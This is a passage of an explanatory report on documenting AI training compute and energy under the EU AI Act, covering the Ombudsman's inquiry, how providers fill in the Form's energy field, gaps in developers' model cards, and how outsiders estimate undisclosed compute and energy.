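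The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes how the Commission had answered Lagodinsky. He had suggested that it amend the Code to match the Act. The Commission replied that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho asked it to do three things, and to hold a first meeting by 20 March:

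- respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting
- clarify why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code
- explain how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU

The Commission has a point about amendments, because rewriting the parts of the Code it disliked would weaken the reason for having independent drafters. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

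The Commission could assess the provision without rewriting it. It concluded that the Code meets Article 53, which includes the energy item through Annex XI, so it almost certainly had some view on whether "N/A" satisfies the annex. It could also have approved the Code and added a sentence on how it interprets "cannot be estimated". Providers would then have known what to do, and the experts' text would have stayed the same.

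The inquiry was still open when Anjinho presented her annual report for 2025. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists it among three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration. The third question lost its practical importance in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus ended approval by implementing act. The Omnibus also strengthens Lagodinsky's legal argument, because a code with only "limited legal effect" is a poor basis for an exemption from a binding duty.

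Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to deliver what the Act intends on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman's decisions do not bind the Commission, and closing an inquiry does not change the Form. Only the EU courts can give a binding answer on whether "N/A" is compatible with Annex XI. Until they do, a provider that enters "N/A" is relying on the Code and on the Commission's general approval of it.

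### Writing the entry

For most providers an estimate is the safer choice, because it satisfies both the Act and the Form. The provider in the earlier example could enter 6.8 × 10^3 MWh as the amount and describe its method like this:

> This figure is a central estimate, with a range of 5,100 to 8,500 MWh. It is based on 200,000 H100 days from the job log, published measurements of 970 to 1,100 watts per GPU including the rest of the server, and a PUE of 1.1 to 1.6. The cloud company refused on 3 March to supply meter readings or its PUE. The estimate covers the same training stages as the compute entry and excludes failed experiments.

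This is well within the 100 words the third draft recommended for the field. The range matters most because the amount field holds only one number, and giving that number to two significant figures suggests more certainty than the provider has. Naming the withheld data is useful even though the entry is not "N/A", since the AI Office could ask the cloud company for the data or at least see which suppliers regularly refuse to share it.

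An "N/A" needs a better explanation than an estimate does. The Form requires only the type of missing information, so "PUE and server power" would complete the field. It would not show that an estimate was impossible, and the table suggests that it wasn't. A provider that wants its "N/A" to survive a challenge under Annex XI should also record:

- whom it asked for the data, when, and what answer it received
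- why published measurements for the same or a similar chip would not do
- what a calculation from GPU-hours or training compute would give, and why that result is too uncertain to enter

The last item is awkward because a provider that can state a range has arguably made an estimate, in which case the Form's condition for "N/A" no longer holds. The strongest case for "N/A" is probably a model trained on a cloud company's own new chip, with no published power rating or outside measurements, under a contract that charges by the finished job rather than by the hour. Even then, the provider would have to explain how it completed the compute and training-time fields.

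The exemption covers information missing from a compute or hardware provider. It does not cover a developer that deleted its own job logs, which may be a common problem for older models whose documentation is due in August 2027. It is also hard to invoke for a run in a German data centre, because the operator must give each customer a yearly energy statement.

A supplier's refusal to share energy data also becomes a weaker reason for entering "N/A" over time. A developer that trained a model in 2024 could not have known what the Form would contain, but one that signs a cloud contract now can ask for server-level energy readings, or at least the average PUE for the months of the run, as a condition of the deal. Small developers may lack the bargaining power to get this, and should keep the request and the refusal on file. If the supplier later provides the data, a signatory should replace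 the "N/A" with a figure and keep the earlier version, as the Code requires when relevant facts change.

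## Finding the figures in voluntary cards

Anyone outside the AI Office looking for a model's training compute or energy figures has to start with what its developer chose to publish, usually a model card (a short structured summary), a system card (a much longer document, mostly about safety tests) or a technical report. The leading commercial developers rarely give either figure. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often give GPU-hours, and a few give emissions.

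In broad terms, OpenAI and Google published these figures until 2022 and then stopped, but most other developers had never published an energy figure.

### What developers published up to 2022

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has a table of training compute for every model in the family. The largest, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the 6 · P · D formula. OpenAI did not publish how much electricity the training used. The commonly cited figure of 1,287 MWh comes from a later analysis led by Google researchers.

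Three large models followed in 2022. Google's paper on PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, gave the number and type of chips, their utilisation, training compute of roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and emissions of about 271 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meta estimated emissions of 75 tonnes for OPT-175B and released the engineers' logbook of the training run. The BLOOM collaboration reported energy use of 433 MWh and emissions of about 25 tonnes.

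The original documents are worth checking because later tables alter the numbers. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists BLOOM at 520 MWh and 30 tonnes. Both are 1.2 times the original figures, as they would be if a PUE of 1.2 had been applied. The paper also lists Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model at 356 MWh and 14 tonnes. At the carbon intensity Meta used, 14 tonnes corresponds to about 36 MWh, which is the figure in Meta's paper for that model. The 356 MWh figure is Meta's estimate for OPT-175B.

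In March 2023, OpenAI broke with earlier practice by withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training method from its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had documented the original PaLM in detail.

### The leading developers' cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section called "Model Data and Training". OpenAI says there that it trained the model on diverse datasets, filtered the data and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering. The section doesn't give the parameter count, processor type, or any compute or energy figures.

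Executives disclosed information about the hardware instead. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive and an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 "server racks". Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, which would make 7.2 million GPUs, so Brockman's number is clearly the right one. Without the length of the run, his number gives neither compute nor energy, since 100,000 GPUs deliver 72 million GPU-hours in 30 days and 216 million in 90.

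Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It includes a long assessment of the model's welfare, but its table of contents has no entry for compute, hardware or energy. The training section covers data sources, the web crawler and the later stages that make the model an assistant. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) read the new card closely in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training section and those of earlier editions.

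Google's cards come closest to raising the subject, under the heading "Implementation and Sustainability". The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names the company's own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and describes their advantages. The hardware text in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* ends by calling the chips' efficiencies "aligned with Google's commitment to operate sustainably". Neither card gives a quantity that could be used in a calculation, such as the number of chips or how long Google used them.

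The table compares these with other large developers' well-documented models, some of which are more than a year old. "No" means the developer did not state the figure directly, even if a reader could calculate it.

| Model | Parameters | Compute in FLOP | GPU-hours | Energy or emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (August 2025, open weights) | 117 billion, 5.1 billion active | No | 2.1 million | No |
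| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | No | No | No | No |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | No | No | No | No |
| Meta Llama 4 Scout (April 2025, open weights) | 109 billion, 17 billion active | No | 5.0 million | 1,354 tonnes |
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024, open weights) | 123 billion | No | No | Emissions, in a separate 2025 study |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024, open weights) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | No | 2.8 million | No |
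| Alibaba Qwen3-235B (2025, open weights) | 235 billion, 22 billion active | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K2 (2025, open weights) | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | No | No | No |

The parameter column reveals nothing extra about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters. GPU-hours, however, can't be recovered from the finished model. Alibaba and Moonshot AI withheld their GPU-hours but published their token counts, 36 trillion and 15.5 trillion respectively, which are enough to apply the architecture formula.

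### Developers that publish more

OpenAI discloses training compute for some models but not others. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in years, and stated in the model card that training took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. The company evidently has the records and is willing to publish them for a model it does not market as its best.

Meta has published GPU-hours and emissions for several generations of Llama, and readers can use these to calculate an energy figure. The developers of Apertus and OLMo go further and describe what their energy figures leave out.

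Open weights do not guarantee that these figures are available. NVIDIA hosts Google's open-weight DiffusionGemma and lists 25.2 billion total parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. Another NVIDIA page on the model, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, lists the size of the text and image training data as "Undisclosed". Without a token count, readers cannot use the parameter counts to calculate training compute.

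Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Such assessments count environmental effects from the manufacture of hardware onwards. This one put the model's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gases and 281,000 cubic metres of water, and that of a 400-token answer at 1.14 grams and 45 millilitres. The model totals combine training with use up to January 2025, and Mistral published no electricity figure, so readers cannot work out the training energy. The assessment still covers more of a commercial model's environmental effects than anything Mistral's larger competitors have released.

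AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed compute, energy and emissions figures in 2024 but none of them in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 figures were 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, 570 to 760 MWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of emissions. The energy range is plausible for that much compute, but the emissions range is so wide that it is nearly meaningless. Its upper end matches 760 MWh at roughly the American average carbon intensity, and its lower end would require almost carbon-free electricity.

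### Energy per prompt

Since 2025, the energy figures companies have been most willing to publicise are for a single chatbot request. These figures cover only inference, so readers cannot work out training energy from them.

For two years, the best-known figure of this kind was an outside estimate that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a web search. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to February 2023, when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A researcher then applied that cost ratio to energy, multiplying Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Google had published that figure in 2009, when search worked quite differently, and Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI.

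Even so, when Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles in April 2025 by searching for "ChatGPT energy consumption", they found that 53% repeated either the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison. Only 5% explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how the company had calculated the figure. That August, Google published both a figure and a method for its chatbot, Gemini. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) reported that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

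Google's figure also depends heavily on what the company counts. Counting only the active TPUs and GPUs would have given 0.10 watt-hours, according to *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, a copy of the announcement published by the trade association techUK. The fuller figure is 2.4 times as high because it adds the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, and data centre overhead.

Mytton explains in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered the energy in live operation but calculated emissions and water from averages across its data centres. The emissions figure is market-based, so Google's purchases of clean electricity lower it. Dividing the 0.03 grams of emissions by the 0.24 watt-hours of energy gives about 0.13 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American average used in many published estimates. The energy figure is therefore more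 informative than the emissions figure.

Google's figure is a median, so it does not show how much electricity the heaviest half of prompts use. Google did not publish the mean or the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate the service's total electricity use. The figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not hours-long programming tasks done by an agent. It also dates quickly. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the paper behind the announcement, reports that emissions for the median prompt fell by a factor of 44 in one year.

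Google also publishes carbon figures for its chips, which Google Cloud says "do not represent model-level emissions". Neither these figures nor the footprint Google has published for a prompt gives the energy used to train Gemini.

### What the surveys counted

The most direct test of the claim that disclosure stopped is in *Misinformation by Omission*. Luccioni and colleagues took all 754 models from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models. They sorted each into one of three classes:

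- **Direct disclosure:** the developer reported energy or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- **Indirect disclosure:** the developer published training compute data or released the weights, so that outsiders could estimate training or inference impacts.
- **No disclosure:** neither of these.

From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed anything directly, and 17% of models came with data that allowed an indirect estimate. Disclosure improved from 2019. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply. By early 2025, most new notable models again came with neither a direct disclosure nor the data for an indirect estimate.

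Even in the best year before the decline, nine out of ten notable models came without an energy or emissions figure. The change in compute disclosure matters more, since OpenAI and Google had published exact totals for their largest models and then stopped. Part of the fall in the direct share may also reflect companies displacing universities on Epoch AI's list, which would have lowered the average even if no developer had changed its policy.

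The indirect class is also broad. It includes developers that release weights but give no token count or GPU-hours, even though outsiders could then measure only the energy of running the model. For training, the more useful statistic is that 15% of Epoch AI's listed models have direct data on processor hours.

Luccioni and colleagues also looked at which models people were using, based on traffic data published by OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, only Llama 3.3 70B had direct environmental data, while DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo had indirect data. Measured in tokens, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure and 2% to the Llama model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers comparing models, so the shares would be different for the general public. The share for models with no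 disclosure would quite possibly be higher, given how many people use ChatGPT.

Gaps in the data affect one of the paper's summary statistics, the range for pre-training energy, which it gives as 0.8 to 3,500 MWh with Llama 4 Scout at the top. The energy cell for Llama 3.1 405B is a question mark because Meta published GPU-hours and emissions but not electricity use. Its GPU-hours at rated power come to about 21,600 MWh, six times the paper's maximum.

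Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as data, labour, compute and risks. For the first edition, in 2023, the team collected public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest the result. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100 (Stanford, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists IBM at the top with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at the bottom with 14 each. It also reports that all thirteen companies share little or no information about environmental impact.

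Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. These drops are weak evidence about compute and energy, because the scores cover many subjects and the team revised its indicators between editions. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, covers which Google products supply user data for training, and Google gets no point for it. The AI21 case is better evidence because it concerns the same company and the same three figures a year apart.

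According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Why developers withhold the figures

Developers withhold compute figures mainly because of competition. When OpenAI left them out of its GPT-4 report, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition weighed more heavily than safety in the decision. Rivals can use a compute total to estimate what a result cost. If they also have the parameter count, they can work out how much data the developer used, and from the price per token they can start to guess at profit margins.

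xAI has made a related argument in court. California's Training Data Transparency Act has required developers to publish summaries of their training datasets since January 2026. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that xAI challenged the law as a violation of its trade secrets and of the First Amendment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their summaries by the deadline. The law concerns data and not compute, but a company that regards a dataset summary as a trade secret is unlikely to volunteer its GPU-hours.

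Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies list their ingredients and drug companies list side effects, and both industries remain competitive. But those disclosures are compulsory, so no company loses by making them first, whereas an AI developer that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. The comparison therefore supports a common rule more than voluntary disclosure. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though it does not compete to build the most capable model and has less to lose.

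The competition argument is also stronger for some figures than for others. Parameter and token counts reveal design choices. A compute total rounded to one significant figure reveals much less, and an energy figure less still, because it gives only a rough idea of the compute. A rival who knew which chip was used could estimate the compute more closely, but would probably already have an estimate from the developer's data centres and hardware purchases. Nvidia and OpenAI advertised the 100,000 GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers are sometimes willing to disclose scale when the number makes good publicity.

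The safety argument for withholding details of a powerful model is that they help others build one without the same precautions. This has some force for training methods but very little for a total in FLOP or megawatt-hours, because an imitator could learn from it how much compute or energy to use but not how to train the model. The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

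Developers may also fear that people will misuse whatever they publish. This happened to a 2019 academic paper by Strubell and colleagues, which estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for an unusually expensive automated search for a model design. Newspapers reported that training an AI model emits as much as five cars in their lifetimes, although the same paper put one ordinary training run at about 12 kilograms. But withholding figures has not stopped bad ones from spreading. The 3 watt-hour figure circulated for so long partly because no company had published a better one. The "five cars" figure is also now too low for large models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3.1 family, 40 times the 2019 estimate.

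Without the developer's figures, even basic comparisons between models depend on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) had to rely on such evidence to argue which of the two OpenAI models took more compute.

### Cards since August 2025

The EU duty to document compute and energy began on 2 August 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated one day earlier, names TPUs in its hardware paragraph but gives no quantities. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro contains more information than its predecessors about data, distribution and intended uses, but its hardware paragraph is the same apart from the model's name. Google DeepMind (2026) kept the same heading and again named TPUs in its 30 July 2026 card for a robotics model.

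Some cards now use European regulatory terms. The robotics card has a field for "Model dependencies", a term that also appears in the Act's public summaries of training content. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider in Europe and refers to the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the Code and a Californian law. Neither change came with a compute or energy figure. OpenAI's description of its training data became shorter. The card for GPT-5.6 listed kinds of sources, such as publicly available information from the internet, while the card for GPT-6 Astra mentioned only "diverse datasets".

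The data descriptions may have moved to another document, because the Act requires providers to publish a summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the day before the system card. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open-weight Gemma 4 family, is dated 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Large developers have therefore produced the document that the Act requires them to make public. The Act requires only a private record of compute and energy, and the cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still give no figures for either.

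Public pressure may do what the Act does not. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), an AI policy primer, describes ambitious international regulation as unrealistic for now and presents environmental labels and a coalition of willing companies as more promising. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France and two United Nations agencies launched in February 2025, already offers tools for measuring and reporting a system's footprint. A year and a half after the launch, the primer still found that transparency was not a priority for many companies in the sector.

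## Estimating figures a developer has not published

When a developer publishes neither compute nor energy figures, outsiders estimate them from other information, such as a GPU count, a remark about cost or the model's test scores. Epoch AI's database is the main public collection of such estimates. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the database has a training compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models but a utilisation rate for only 63, so most estimates based on hardware use an assumed utilisation rate.

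### From hardware and training time

An analyst who knows the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run can use the same hardware formula that a provider uses. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains how to fill the gaps. If a Google paper doesn't name the chip used, the analyst may assume the generation of TPU that Google was using that year. If the utilisation is missing, the analyst takes it from similar models, where it is usually 30% to 50%.

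The page's example is an image model that OpenAI described in 2020 as taking roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. OpenAI did not give the number format, so the calculation assumes 16 bits, along with 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It had only second-hand reports, which it used to make rough estimates of the hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure.

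### From parameters, data or cost

Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute from the model's size and training data when it can, because this avoids guessing the hardware utilisation. Estimating from GPU-hours can give a similar result. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the GPU-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from the parameters and tokens.

Frontier developers rarely publish either input, and a partial statement may not help much. Epoch AI mentions developers that describe their data only as "trillions" of tokens, which could mean 2 trillion or 20 trillion.

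Remarks about cost are sometimes more useful. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million GPU-hours, which deliver about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from the same remark. The range is wide because "a few tens of millions" is vague and because a developer's cost per GPU-hour depends on its contracts.

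### From benchmark scores

If a developer reveals nothing about training, the model's test results still contain some information, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
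4. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

The curve shifts over time because newer training methods achieve the same score with less compute. A curve fitted to old models would therefore overstate the compute used to train a new model. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method in mid-2025 by hiding models whose compute it knew and estimating them from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. These are the published results for single models:

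| Hidden model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

A factor of 2.2 is good for a method that needs no training details, but the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B is on the wrong side of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. The same thing happened when Epoch AI hid the whole Llama 3 family, and a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The real error for closed models may also be larger, because the test could only use models with known compute, most of which have open weights.

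Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing more computation while they answer. Nearly all leading models now work this way, so the method is much less useful for them. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo with Meta's Movie Gen, which people rated lower. It put Movie Gen's compute at slightly under 10^25 FLOP and concluded that Sora and Veo probably exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI later listed Movie Gen's video model at only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes that conclusion much weaker.

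Using these estimates to study how well compute predicts ability would be circular, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies.

### From data centres and spending

Satellite images and building permits show roughly how much power a data centre can supply, and power limits the number of chips. On its *Estimation* page for GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the equipment that links the servers, and by a discount of 0.85. For an H100 rated at 700 watts, this comes to about 1,200 watts. A cluster with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 83,000 H100s. If they all worked on one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

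That number is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the same site may also run experiments or answer users' requests. It also depends on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or almost 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. The site uses Amazon's own chips, though cooling may account for some of the difference from the H100 figure. An analyst who applied the H100 figure to the full 1.1 gigawatts would overstate the site's computing power by about 30%.

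Company accounts can also give an upper limit on training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year. At their assumed prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy 47 to 94 million GPU-hours in total for all experiments and final training runs.

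### GPT-4.5 from GPU count to energy

OpenAI, for example, has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI gives low and high estimates, at the 10th and 90th percentiles, for both the size of the cluster and the length of the run. For each, it sees a 10% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 10% chance that it is above the high one. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

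In the table, the central values for GPUs and days are the geometric means of Epoch AI's pairs, and the utilisation is Epoch AI's usual range of 30% to 50%. The power range is the one used earlier for H100 servers when a provider has no meter readings, and its central value is based on Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4. The PUE is in the lower half of the typical range because a large cloud company runs the site.

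| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 184 million | 396 million |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | 9.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| Power per GPU, with its share of the server | 970 W | 1,070 W | 1,100 W |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| **Training energy** | 92 GWh | 240 GWh | 570 GWh |

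The results in the outer columns are less likely than they look, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If the inputs vary independently, there is roughly an 80% chance that the compute lies between 1.4 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the energy lies between 135 and 415 GWh. Denain and Wu address this with a simulation that draws 50,000 random combinations of inputs and measures the spread of results.

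The energy estimate is slightly tighter than the compute estimate because converting GPU-hours to energy doesn't require knowing the utilisation, and engineers have measured the power of H100 servers fairly well. The number of GPUs contributes the most uncertainty to both totals, so a developer would help outsiders a lot by disclosing that number alone.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the central estimate implies a cost of about $370 million. Denain and Wu put the cost of all the final runs behind the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period at about $500 million. The two figures are consistent, but this confirms very little because both use the same assumptions about GPT-4.5.

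### Epoch AI's latest estimates

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record, and each label stands for a 90% range:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 30

A record with an assumed utilisation can still be "Confident". Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate as an example of "Speculative".

The next table combines Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025, with its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP and its later article on GPT-5.

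| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | xAI's statements, hardware and training time |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2.1 × 10^26 | Not given in the table |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remark about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Above 10^25, no number | Ability, and Google's resources |
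| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Grok 3, scaled up using xAI's statements |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less than GPT-4.5, no number | OpenAI's focus on post-training |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 (2026) | None found | |

Some of these estimates have changed. The mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, apparently based on its benchmark scores, and the September table gave a figure more than three times as high. *Power & grid demand*, an unsigned website that displays Epoch AI's data, gives about 4 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and about 6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If these are later revisions, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 has risen about sixfold without OpenAI publishing a compute figure.

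Epoch AI seems to have published no training compute estimates for 2026 frontier models. Its summary of findings still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though parts of that page look out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten items from 4 November to 3 December 2026, and none estimates the training compute of a named model. Its recent work is more about companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much computing capacity five leading developers use in total, but dividing a company's total among its models requires further information.

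GPT-6 Astra's training compute can be roughly estimated from the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI's president mentioned. If they were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, or about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days. The chips are newer and faster than H100s, so the true total is probably higher.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of energy. It starts from 246 million H100-hours and multiplies by 700 watts, by 2.03 for other computing hardware, by 1.2 for PUE and by 0.75 because chips draw less than their rated power on average. The GPU-hours figure is based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

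Dividing 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP by those GPU-hours implies a utilisation of 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical, so the two figures don't fit together perfectly. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the run, or the figures may come from different versions of the estimate.

### How accurate the estimates have been

The best-documented failure is Strubell and colleagues' 2019 estimate that Google's automated model-design search produced 284 tonnes of emissions. Patterson and colleagues (2021), a mostly Google team with access to the company's records, put the true amount at about 3.2 tonnes, which means the estimate was 88 times too high.

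Most of the error came from Strubell and colleagues' assumption that the search trained full-size models. Google had searched with a much smaller model and enlarged only the winning design, so the assumption made the estimate about 19 times too high. The remaining factor of almost five came from assuming ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, when Google had used its own, more efficient chips in a data centre with less overhead.

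Better chip data would have corrected only the smaller part of this error. An outsider today could make a similar mistake by assuming that a company used its whole cluster for one pre-training run when half of it was running experiments.

More recently, Anthropic corrected a compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying that Anthropic had contacted him after he published an article on the model. The company told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, 10^26 was about three times too high. Anthropic gave no exact figure, so outsiders cannot measure the error precisely.

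Two disclosures by Inflection AI, another American developer, allow an indirect check of the GPT-4 estimate. The company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and later wrote that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than its weaker predecessor. If Inflection-2.5 actually took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This minimum is about a fifth higher than Epoch AI's estimate, a small gap for a number based on second-hand reports. The check assumes that Inflection AI knew GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI had not published.

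Meta disclosed 5.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI disclosed 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b. Combined with the compute in Epoch AI's table, these imply utilisations of 23% and 66% of the 16-bit peak. An analyst who assumed 40% would have overestimated Scout's compute by about 70% and underestimated gpt-oss-120b's by about 40%. The 66% may be off because OpenAI did not publish a token count. Still, the usual range for utilisation looks too narrow, so estimates based on it could be wrong even when the GPU-hours are exact.

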